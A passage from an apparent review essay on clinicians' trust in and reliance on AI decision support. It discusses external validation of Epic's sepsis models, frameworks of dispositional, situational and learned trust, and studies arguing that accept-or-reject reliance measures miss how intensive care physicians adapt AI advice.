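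This arithmetic holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they change too. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the current sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of health record software, at three hospitals around Boston. Although sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, a smaller share of alerts was correct in the older group (14 per cent, compared with 23 per cent), because specificity fell from 99 per cent in the younger group to 68 per cent in the older. Presumably many older patients have abnormal results for reasons other than sepsis.

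Performance also depends on how each hospital collects its data. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (2019) found that when a hospital measures a model's inputs less precisely than the developers did, discrimination gets worse and the predicted probabilities become too extreme. This could happen if staff counted breaths less carefully, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

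However, how well performance holds up across such differences also depends partly on the tool. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared services within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95 per cent of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38 per cent in intensive care. Scores with fixed rules lost discrimination where their component variables weakened, while machine learning models were more stable.

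### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a tool that performed worse than advertised when tested elsewhere. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, so it seldom alerted doctors to a case they were missing.

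Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way partly learns to predict what doctors already suspect. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

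The model's AUROC varied by hospital, so Michigan's 0.63 was not its true score either. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies and got an average of 0.65, but in one of those studies the AUROC ranged across nine hospitals from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned it this way. It beat the first version at every site and on every measure. Its AUROC fell below Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86 only at Michigan, where it was 0.82. The table gives the results when each site sets its alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

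| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds don't transfer between sites either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. In August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, using the new version and more than 100 organisations still using the original.

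Even within a single hospital system, the new version's measured performance varies with the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and found an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three established definitions. Under one of these, the average calibration error (ECE) was 0.05, which was larger than the average risk, since only 2.9 per cent of encounters met the definition. The model's scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent chance of sepsis.

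The unit of analysis matters just as much. When Tuttle and colleagues used only each patient's highest score from the relevant period, the AUROC was 0.86. When they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and only 4 per cent of alerts were right. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version of the model, without local tuning, which may partly explain the poor result.

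Epic's separate sepsis model for children shows why the promise on scope and equity is needed. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model identified 36 per cent of sepsis cases overall but 22 per cent of those among Black children. The article adds that clinicians can be nearly certain a child without an alert does not have sepsis, because 99 per cent of such children did not. But only 189 visits involved sepsis, so a model that never raised an alert would have done as well on this measure. Epic replied that the study and the model used different criteria for sepsis, and that each organisation validates and configures the model for its own patients.

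### The case for local validation

Defenders of the performance view can accept all of this. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, and performance will vary with them. They conclude that researchers should do more validation and keep monitoring models in use. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before deployment, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians, and to budget for continued monitoring. Epic agrees, at least in principle. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson says that local validation is consistent with the company's guidance to customers.

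Basing trust on tested performance still seems the right response to the Epic case. External testing showed that the first model was weak, and later tests could show that its replacement was better. Without performance as the basis for trust, hospitals would have had no good reason to prefer the second version.

Local validation has drawbacks, though. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning the second version, which a small hospital may take years to accumulate. Monitoring also becomes harder once clinicians can see the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which researchers use in identifying sepsis. The alert can then help create the evidence that it was right. Running the tool silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, avoids this problem, but the hospital doesn't benefit from the tool during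 that time.

The reply also means that clinicians are supposed to trust the Epic model as used at their own hospital, with that hospital's threshold and patients, rather than the Epic model in general. Whether the model deserves trust there depends partly on the hospital's own work.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often say they want this kind of evidence. Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, interviewed 14 physicians, as well as nurse coordinators and patients, about a planned tool to predict survival after heart pump implantation. The physicians talked mainly about accuracy and validation in relevant patients. Some would accept a score of around 70 per cent, while others wanted more than 90. One asked for predictive values instead of sensitivity and specificity. This is a sensible request from someone who has to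 act on a result, but predictive values depend more directly on prevalence, so the physician would need local figures.

In *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 patients and 64 staff in Norwegian clinical neurophysiology, which tests the function of nerves, muscles and the brain. In written comments, respondents often tied their trust to documented clinical performance and representative training data. Of the staff, 61 per cent said that training on Norwegian data would increase their trust, compared with 6 per cent for data from outside Europe. Some said that using AI systems that performed badly had lowered their trust in such tools more broadly. A hospital that deploys a weak tool may therefore make it harder to introduce a good one. Respondents also wanted tools to agree with clinicians' judgement, which fits the performance view less well, because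 a tool that always agreed with the doctor would never correct a mistake.

Dunker and colleagues also presented physicians with a scenario in which a technician uses an AI system, described as being as accurate as a physician, to decide that a patient with suspected carpal tunnel syndrome doesn't need to see a specialist. More than 20 per cent of the physicians did not trust the decision as much as their own, and another 20 per cent were unsure. Only 22 physicians took part, so each percentage represents a handful of people. The physicians may have objected to a technician making a decision that would otherwise fall to a doctor, or worried about who would answer for a mistake, rather than doubted the software's accuracy.

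## The view that trust depends on the user, the situation and the institution

Clinicians can respond very differently to the same advice from the same tool. Nicolson and colleagues found that the clinicians they studied varied widely in how much they relied on one ultrasound model. Bruun and colleagues changed how much weight people gave a survival estimate just by changing its stated source.

Results like these support the view that trust and reliance depend mainly on the user, the situation and what the hospital expects. If reliance changes while accuracy stays the same, something else must explain the change. A hospital that buys a more accurate tool may therefore benefit little if its staff have no time to read the output, or if nobody will support them when they act on it.

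The same person can also respond differently from hour to hour, as when an emergency physician at Duke can't take a Sepsis Watch call during a resuscitation. Differences between hospitals are harder to interpret because a tool's accuracy usually varies between them as well. If nurses in Michigan ignored more of the newer Epic model's alerts than nurses in Oregon, they might simply be responding to the higher share of false alarms in Michigan.

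This argument is limited, though, because an experiment that gives everyone the same advice keeps accuracy constant. It can show that other things matter, but not how much accuracy matters. It is better evidence for why clinicians differ from one another than for the claim that the tool's quality is unimportant.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir published a widely used version of this view in 2015, based on their review of 127 experiments on trust in automation. Their model divides the variation in trust into three layers.

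Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the tool. For example, two nurses might start on the same ward on the same day, and one might assume a sepsis alert is probably right while the other assumes it is probably a nuisance.

Situational trust depends on the difficulty of the task, the user's workload and the risks involved. A physician may accept a suggested antibiotic for a stable patient but check the same suggestion more carefully for a patient in septic shock.

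Learned trust comes from a tool's reputation and the user's experience with it or similar tools. For example, the intensive care staff in Modesto had trouble trusting alerts after so many false positives.

People may also carry distrust over from one technology to another. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. An intensive care physician who also does AI research said people were "getting burnt out by the term", and eight of the 11 preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Darla and colleagues interpret this fatigue as learned trust, shaped by earlier technologies. The preference is weak evidence for that, because the alert without the AI label also presented the advice in terms of clinical reasoning, which may be what the clinicians liked.

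Accuracy matters in this model because users learn from how well a tool performs. Hoff and Bashir's model is therefore broadly compatible with the performance view, and it describes how performance comes to affect users' trust and what can prevent that. A nurse who never finds out which alerts were right cannot learn much from them, so her disposition and circumstances presumably affect her trust more. The layers also need different remedies. Better feedback may correct learned trust, but it won't help a nurse who has six other patients to see.

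### Stakes and difficulty

Darla and colleagues also surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, about whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient.

| Patient | Clinicians who said they would trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% (43 of 57) |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% (27 of 57) |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% (25 of 57) |
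| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44% (25 of 57) |

The same people answered all four questions, so differences between respondents cannot explain the fall in trust. Darla and colleagues describe a gradient, with trust decreasing as patients get sicker, but only the result for the stable patient differed significantly from the others. Clinicians therefore seem to become warier once a patient is not stable, and not much warier after that.

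Darla and colleagues attribute the difference to situational trust. It could also reflect expectations about performance, because the questions were about AI in general rather than a tool with a stated accuracy. Respondents may have assumed that AI works less well for sicker patients. They would have had some reason to, because in the comparison of hospital services described earlier, far fewer clinical variables were significantly associated with sepsis in intensive care than in the emergency department. If respondents did assume this, the difference in their trust would be appropriate under the performance view. A survey could separate the two explanations by stating the same accuracy for every kind of patient.

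The answers were also hypothetical. Only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice, and nobody observed what they did with its advice.

A smaller exercise in the same study complicates the idea that higher stakes lower trust. Five of the clinicians discussed a 54-year-old man in septic shock and considered AI advice on five treatment decisions. They were sceptical of advice on the first fluids and antibiotics, which standard protocols largely settle. They were more receptive to advice on later fluids, the choice of drug to raise his blood pressure and whether to start steroids. The man was critically ill throughout, so the severity of his illness can't explain the difference. The later decisions were harder, and the clinicians may have found help more useful there.

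The exercise involved only five people, so it isn't conclusive. It does suggest that researchers should measure stakes and difficulty separately, because high stakes increase the harm from wrong advice and difficulty increases the value of correct advice. A survey question that refers only to "critically ill patients" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Workload

Heavy workload and high stakes, which occur together on a bad night in intensive care, may have opposite effects on whether clinicians check AI advice. A busy clinician has less time to check, which can make accepting the advice more tempting, but has more reason to check when the decision could kill the patient.

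A heavy workload probably favours whichever response takes the least effort, so whether it favours acceptance depends on the design of the alert. Darla and colleagues showed their interviewees two mock alerts about intravenous fluids. One asked the clinician to accept or reject a change of fluid, so a busy doctor who ignored it would in effect reject the advice. The other announced that the system had already ordered the new fluid, so ignoring it would mean accepting the change, and a clinician who disagreed would have to cancel the order. Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred the alert that left the choice to them, but Darla and colleagues warn that busy staff may miss or postpone optional alerts.

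Workload may affect trust and reliance differently. In a simulation where 126 people chose the safest route for a military convoy, trust in the automated aid fell as workload rose. A clinician on a busy shift could trust a tool less and still follow it more often, because they don't have time to check its advice.

Shamszare, Chaudhry, Berenji and Choudhury (2025) model clinicians' trust as a function of their expertise, their workload, the patient's outcome, the difficulty of the diagnosis and the accuracy of the AI. They take a systems approach, which makes sense because the influences are hard to separate. A difficult diagnosis, for instance, takes longer and so adds to the workload. The patient's outcome is an unreliable guide to the quality of the advice, because a patient can die after sound advice or recover despite bad advice. A clinician who judges a tool by the outcomes of its last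 few patients may therefore trust it too much or too little.

### Stated trust and actual choices

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and behaviour separately in 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were correct, and the researchers had deliberately made the other 11 wrong.

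Participants accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation in every case. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score. Participants then learned whether the AI had been right, and won or lost ten points depending on their choice.

Trust scores were about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, after adjustment for other factors. Participants gave these ratings before they saw the feedback, so they must have noticed something about the quality of the advice, or at least about the cases that came with it. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50 per cent) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16 per cent), if unrecorded decisions count as rejections. Without those decisions, the figures are 52 and 13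 per cent.

Participants made the right choice in 942 of 1,428 decisions, or 66 per cent. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 48 per cent of the time and rejecting every one 52 per cent, so participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still accepted much of the bad advice. They gave the first wrong recommendation an average trust score of about 3.5, near the middle of the scale, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it.

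Participants never recorded a diagnosis of their own, so the 50 per cent figure may include people who would have made the same mistake without the AI, and nobody can calculate RAIR or RSR from these data.

The study gives mixed support to the idea of dispositional trust. Participants who said at the start that they would like to use AI gave higher trust scores, but those who reported greater general trust in AI did not clearly do so. Trust in one recommendation also predicted trust in the next, which could reflect learned trust or a tendency of some people to rate everything highly.

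Participants in the vignette study trusted recommendations less when they thought the case would be hard to diagnose without AI, whereas clinicians in the Emory exercise were more open to advice on harder decisions. One possible explanation is that difficulty makes people want advice but also makes it harder for them to judge it. The Emory clinicians were discussing decisions in their own field, while most people in the vignette study were nurses assessing diagnoses, which may be outside their usual role. Someone who can't diagnose a case may also be unable to check the AI's diagnosis. This explanation fits an exploratory analysis, in which the gap in trust between correct and wrong advice was smaller on harder cases.

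Time pressure made no obvious difference. Half the participants had 45 seconds for each case and accepted 51 per cent of the wrong advice, while those with no limit accepted 49 per cent. But the two groups read different cases, and 45 seconds may have been enough for most cases. Fictional cases on a screen are also a poor test of how clinicians behave on a full ward.

### Accountability to colleagues

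These studies all treat trust as a relationship between one person and one tool. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, argue that this leaves out organisational accountability, the need for clinicians to show colleagues and their employer that they have acted properly. Clinicians do this all the time, in notes, on forms and in conversation, not only when someone is looking for a person to blame after a mistake. Colleagues trust them partly because they do it competently.

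Procter and colleagues base the argument on ethnography, the close observation of people at work. In the UK breast screening programme they studied, two radiologists read each mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The first reader wrote a brief comment on a form that the second could see and add to. A single word such as "new" could be enough, because both readers knew what a competent radiologist looks for.

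If a woman had cancer, several specialists met to discuss her case. The clinician gave her history, the radiologist described the images and the pathologist reported on the tissue. Anyone with relevant knowledge could ask a question or correct a detail before the clinician recorded a decision. The specialists therefore heard the reasons for a colleague's opinion and could challenge them.

Procter and colleagues also describe radiologists using a prototype designed to replace the first reader. It marked suspicious areas on the mammogram but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to supply their own. One dismissed a row of markers because they were "all on innocent things". Another had noticed that the computer often marked the edge of the film, and decided that a marker showed a flaw in the image. Over time, the radiologists built up an informal knowledge of how the system tended to behave,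 which the researchers call a biography of the system. Hoff and Bashir would call this learned trust. But the knowledge depended on each radiologist's memory and was probably incomplete, and the radiologists would have had to share it for it to be useful to the organisation.

A radiologist who acts on a computer's marker still has to explain the decision to colleagues, and the marker alone is not much of a reason. Radiologists might therefore decline to follow a tool they privately think is accurate, because they could not defend the decision, and a test of the tool's accuracy would not reveal this.

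The prototype produced many false prompts, so a better system might not need to explain itself. Procter and colleagues reply that even a good system's performance can vary between types of lesion and change over time, and that this is hard to detect without some account of what the system is doing. But a hospital that checks results by lesion type and keeps monitoring them could detect much of this without any explanation from the software, so the point supports local validation at least as strongly as it supports explanation.

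Their other, more distinctive reply is that clinicians must keep demonstrating their own trustworthiness, and would still have to explain their decisions even if the software were as good as a radiologist. That seems right, but an institution can change what counts as an adequate explanation. Doctors act on blood tests without explaining the chemistry because the hospital vouches for its laboratory. If hospitals vouched for AI tools in a similar way, "the validated tool flagged it" might become an acceptable reason. This would confirm that the institution matters, but weaken the claim that the tool itself must provide an explanation.

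The ethnography can't show how much accountability affected reliance. Procter and colleagues say the prototype failed to improve results and never entered use partly because it could not account for its behaviour, but its false prompts may have been enough to make it fail. They acknowledge that the studies are not recent, but argue that new technology still has to fit into workplaces where people are accountable to one another.

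### Validation as a shared activity

Before a hospital can vouch for a tool, someone has to decide what counts as good performance. For *If You're Going to Trust the Machine*, Winter and Carusi interviewed seven people developing three AI tools to diagnose pulmonary hypertension, a rare, life-shortening lung disease, at an early stage.

A computer scientist working on one of the tools described how the team tested its accuracy. They divided the heart scans into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this with a different part held back each time. They measured the model's error by comparing its predictions with the diagnoses attached to the scans, so the accuracy figure was only as reliable as those diagnoses. The radiologist on the project considered a diagnosis very robust if a meeting of specialists had made and recorded it. When older data lacked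 such a diagnosis, clinicians sometimes had to go back to the scans and classify the patients again.

The clinicians also watched the developers run into problems and solve them, which a data scientist thought was invaluable for building trust. One clinician then introduced the screening tool to about eight specialists from other centres, who criticised it at length and agreed to collaborate.

Winter and Carusi conclude that trust helps produce validation and also results from it. The interviews support this fairly well. The radiologist relied on other clinicians' diagnoses, and the computer scientist relied on the radiologist, because nobody could check everything personally.

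They also say that it is hard to find any feature of an AI tool that is intrinsic and objective, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. People choose the diagnoses they test a model against, but they can't choose how often the model matches them. For example, the AUROC of Epic's sepsis model varied with the definition of sepsis, but each figure still measured how well the model performed under that definition.

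Taking part in validation could also make people too trusting, because they may be less critical of a tool they helped to build. All three tools were at an early stage, and the data scientist said that the team had not yet followed new patients to see whether those flagged by the screening tool went on to receive a diagnosis. The collaborators' trust had therefore grown before the most demanding test. The Duke nurses who helped to develop Sepsis Watch and spoke well of it may also have been less critical for this reason, although they had seen the system in use.

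### Delegated trust and liability

Most clinicians will never help develop the tools they use. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most of the clinicians said they could not assess an AI system themselves, so they had to trust its developers, or the review boards and regulators that approved it.

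Delegating trust in this way is reasonable, since doctors also prescribe drugs they have not tested themselves. But the trust is only as well founded as the checks behind it, and clinicians may not know what is checked. One clinician, who wanted something like the phased trials for new drugs, told the researchers that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation had no real clinical validation step. The regulation does require a clinical evaluation, although it does not prescribe phased trials like those for drugs. A clinician who misunderstands the approval process could trust an approved tool too little, as this one perhaps did, or too much.

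Some clinicians ran their own tests. One said that for an unusually fit 80-year-old, they would enter an age of 70 to see how the prediction changed. This is a natural way to account for fitness, which the model doesn't include, but the developers presumably tested the model with patients' real ages, so nobody knows how accurate its predictions are for altered ones. The clinician might therefore become more confident in a prediction that is less reliable.

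*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports similar concerns from interviews in another health system. Trust depended on whether a tool had been validated locally, could explain its output, was endorsed by the institution and came with clear accountability. The first two conditions are largely about the tool and the evidence for it, so even clinicians who care about institutional backing don't treat it as a substitute for performance.

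Fear of liability could make clinicians more or less willing to follow AI advice. They may be blamed for following advice that was wrong, or have to explain why they ignored a correct warning. Which fear is stronger presumably depends on the law, the hospital's policy and what the system records. For example, rejecting advice would feel riskier if the system logged every dismissed alert but no reasons for accepting one.

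The clinicians in the Dutch interviews knew that they would answer for decisions influenced by AI, but Mingels and colleagues report that they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertain or wrong output. One of the AI experts suggested that a doctor could point to their use of the model if things went wrong, but added that a doctor who doesn't understand the information can't make an informed decision. These findings are evidence of uncertainty about responsibility, but they don't show whether that uncertainty affects reliance. The original interviews were about what information clinicians wanted, and the researchers did not observe anyone deciding whether to follow a tool. An experiment could give clinicians the same advice under different liability rules and compare what they do.

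### Professions and countries

The scientific publisher Elsevier ran the largest survey on these questions. Knowledgespeak's *Elsevier report highlights nurse exclusion in clinical AI adoption* reports that 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries took part. Elsevier's report, *Clinician of the Future 2026*, says that 49 per cent of them use AI for work and half think it is improving patient care.

Doctors use AI more than nurses do but trust it less, which a simple link between trust and use would not predict. Elsevier's nurses' edition of *Clinician of the Future* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of doctors use AI for work, compared with 41 per cent of nurses. Only 42 per cent of nurses call AI tools trustworthy, and doctors are even less positive.

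Within each profession, the people who trust AI more may well use it more, so this doesn't mean that distrust encourages use. But another factor, plausibly access, must outweigh trust in the comparison between professions. Doctors may have more tasks for which tools exist and more freedom to choose which tools they use. In the same survey, 41 per cent of nurses said that their organisation's decisions rarely or never took adequate account of their views.

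National differences in use are even larger. In the previous year's survey, 71 per cent of respondents in China used AI for work, compared with 36 per cent in the United States and 34 per cent in the United Kingdom. These figures do not show that Chinese clinicians are more trusting by nature, because hospitals in one country may provide more tools or permit more uses, and clinicians who like AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The sample is also small in most countries, with 2,757 people spread across 118 countries, an average of 23 in each.

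The survey covers more than decision support. Among respondents who use AI, 56 per cent use general-purpose tools frequently or always, and 34 per cent use tools made for clinical work that often. A doctor who calls "AI tools" untrustworthy may therefore be thinking of a chatbot rather than a sepsis alert. Elsevier sells clinical AI products, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that clinicians want specialist tools built on high-quality sources.

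### Whether lists of factors predict behaviour

Critics can object that this view can fit almost any result if it includes enough factors. The view's defenders can cite the high stakes if intensive care doctors distrust AI, and the difficulty of the decisions if the same doctors welcome it.

The factors also predict trust only weakly. In the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues, all the measured factors together, including whether the advice was correct, accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in trust scores. The wish to use AI clearly predicted trust in one set of cases but not in the other. At Emory, Darla and colleagues found no significant link between having used AI and trusting it for stable patients, but their sample may have been too small to detect one. These results concern what people say about trust rather than what they do.

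Defenders can reply, fairly convincingly, that users and situations still matter and that the vignette study seems to have left out some of the relevant factors. Consistent differences between participants and between cases accounted for roughly another 32 per cent of the variation in trust, beyond what the measured factors explained. The analysis did not separate the participants' share from the cases' share.

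A list of factors can also be useful without predicting which doctor will ignore which alert. A hospital whose doctors ignore an alert can ask whether it interrupts them, whether they ever learn if it was right, and whether they could defend acting on it. The answers may point to an inexpensive remedy.

The best way to answer the objection that this view explains too much is to change one factor at a time, as Bruun and colleagues did when they varied only the stated source of the advice. Researchers could give clinicians the same cases with and without a time limit, or tell half of them that their hospital had approved the tool. They would also need to include wrong advice. Tun, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, note that trust is valuable only when the thing trusted is reliable. If a hospital's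 approval increased clinicians' acceptance of good and bad advice equally, it would show that institutions influence reliance, but not that they make it more appropriate.

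## The view that trust and reliance are the wrong measures

The performance view and the view that emphasises users and institutions differ on what trust depends on, or should depend on, but both assume that trust and reliance are worth measuring. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Over-Relying on Reliance*. The four researchers, who design and test decision support at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that their field judges tools too narrowly, by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task (which they abbreviate to TRAP). They include some of their own earlier studies in the criticism.

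All four measures suit a simple situation, in which a clinician and a program make the same decision and the clinician accepts or rejects the program's answer. Deciding from a photograph whether a mole is benign or malignant is close to this. The critics say most clinical work doesn't fit this description.

### Four objections

Reliance is often partial. If software recommends both fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure, an intensive care doctor might give the fluids but not the drug. A yes-or-no measure has to count this as acceptance or rejection, and both are misleading.

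Experiments also tend to give the AI an unrealistic role. Participants usually study a case and then see the AI's answer, but on a ward, a sepsis alert may arrive after the doctor has ordered treatment. One Duke physician noticed that sepsis calls came after orders for blood cultures. Such an alert could be unnecessary in the hospital even if it scored well in an experiment. Software that helps a doctor prepare slides for a case meeting may be useful even though nobody consults it for a second opinion.

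The AI's task may be only part of what the clinician is trying to do. Suppose a program wrongly reports a nodule on a chest X-ray and the radiologist agrees. An experiment that scores only the diagnosis would count the radiologist as misled. But in practice the radiologist might recommend a more detailed scan, which would probably correct the mistake. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that even wrong advice can prompt tests or early follow-up that help the patient.

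Clinicians may use a tool in ways its designers did not plan. An explanation meant to help a doctor judge the AI's advice might instead help them talk to a patient or justify a decision to colleagues. In the breast screening programme that Procter and colleagues studied, radiologists constantly had to account for their decisions to one another, so they might value an explanation even if it never changed a diagnosis.

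*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a short position paper without new data, so its examples show what can happen but not how often. The evidence for partial reliance comes mainly from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

### How intensive care clinicians used treatment advice

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) recruited 24 intensive care clinicians, including 15 senior physicians, from one US hospital system. The clinicians thought aloud while making on-screen treatment decisions for patients with sepsis. The AI advice came from a reconstruction of the AI Clinician, a well-known 2018 model that learned from hospital records which doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) were associated with survival.

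Each participant saw four real cases, the first without AI and the other three with an AI recommendation. For fluids and for vasopressors, they chose to start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the model disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

Participants' choices matched the AI's on both treatments in about 42 per cent of decisions with advice and 33 per cent without it. On this measure, the advice made little difference. The recordings showed more variety, and the researchers sorted participants into four groups.

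| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice | Decisions the AI did not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often took some parts and changed, delayed or dropped others | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Took all of it or none of it | 6 of 9 |
| Trust | 2 | Took at least part of it every time | 0 of 6 |

Only the three clinicians in the "consider" group behaved in a way that fits a yes-or-no measure. One negotiator accepted a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some as well. Another broadly agreed with the plan but wanted to try fluids first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. A third, who already agreed with the general approach, was happy to let the AI determine how much fluid to give.

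The agreement rate did not show how much the AI's advice changed clinicians' plans. Plans fully matched the advice in 42 per cent of the 72 decisions where it was given, or about 30, but the researchers identified only 12 in which a clinician changed their whole plan to fit the AI's. Many of the other matches were presumably plans that the clinician would have chosen anyway. A clinician who adopted the AI's recommendation on fluids but not on the vasopressor was counted as disagreeing.

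Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that, of the four patterns, negotiation came closest to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians considered several reasonable plans and overrode the AI for specific reasons. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, since nobody knew which treatment was best. Clinicians who followed only part of a recommendation may have rejected the better part. Ignoring the model may also have been sensible, since it sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her".

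### Later evidence of indirect influence

The group has since replaced the AI Clinician with a newer model and looked more closely at how advice affects reasoning. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. They identified 11 ways the AI's information influenced the physicians, only one of which was outright acceptance.

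A reliance measure would miss some of these influences. In one case, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid, considered giving them, and nine did so. Only one of the six who saw no AI considered them. In another case, a physician disagreed with the AI's advice against vasopressors and, while explaining why, arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease. A researcher counting acceptances would record only a rejection, although the advice had helped advance the physician's reasoning. However, the researchers did not assess whether any of these influences led to better treatment.

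They did so in a separate randomised experiment, published later that year as *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). They gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six difficult cases each, with AI advice on all but one. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the top-rated options in 56.3 per cent of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been only 31.8 per cent.

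Most of that gap reflects the physicians' own competence, since those without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. The remaining difference of about nine percentage points was not statistically significant.

Some plans neighboured the recommendation, meaning they matched it on either fluids or vasopressors and were one step away on the other. When the advice was good, physicians chose these neighbouring plans less often with AI than without it (21 per cent of decisions, compared with 49). When the advice was poor, they seemed to choose them more often (39 per cent, compared with 26), though that increase alone could be due to chance. With poor advice, neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be top-rated than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted weak advice into better plans, probably because a surprising recommendation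 made them reconsider the patient.

This is the best evidence so far that simply counting accepted and rejected advice misses something important, but it is not conclusive. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and there were only six cases. If the best treatment happened to be one step from the poor recommendations, physicians who moved partway towards the AI's advice would look more discerning than they were.

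The same experiment also partly supports the use of reliance measures. Physicians chose the exact plan the AI recommended in 27 per cent of decisions, compared with 8 per cent without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Another group saw only a list of treatments to avoid, and these physicians chose good treatments less often when the list wrongly included them. These are ordinary cases of over-reliance, and the researchers found them by checking whether physicians followed bad advice.

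### Timing, information and quality

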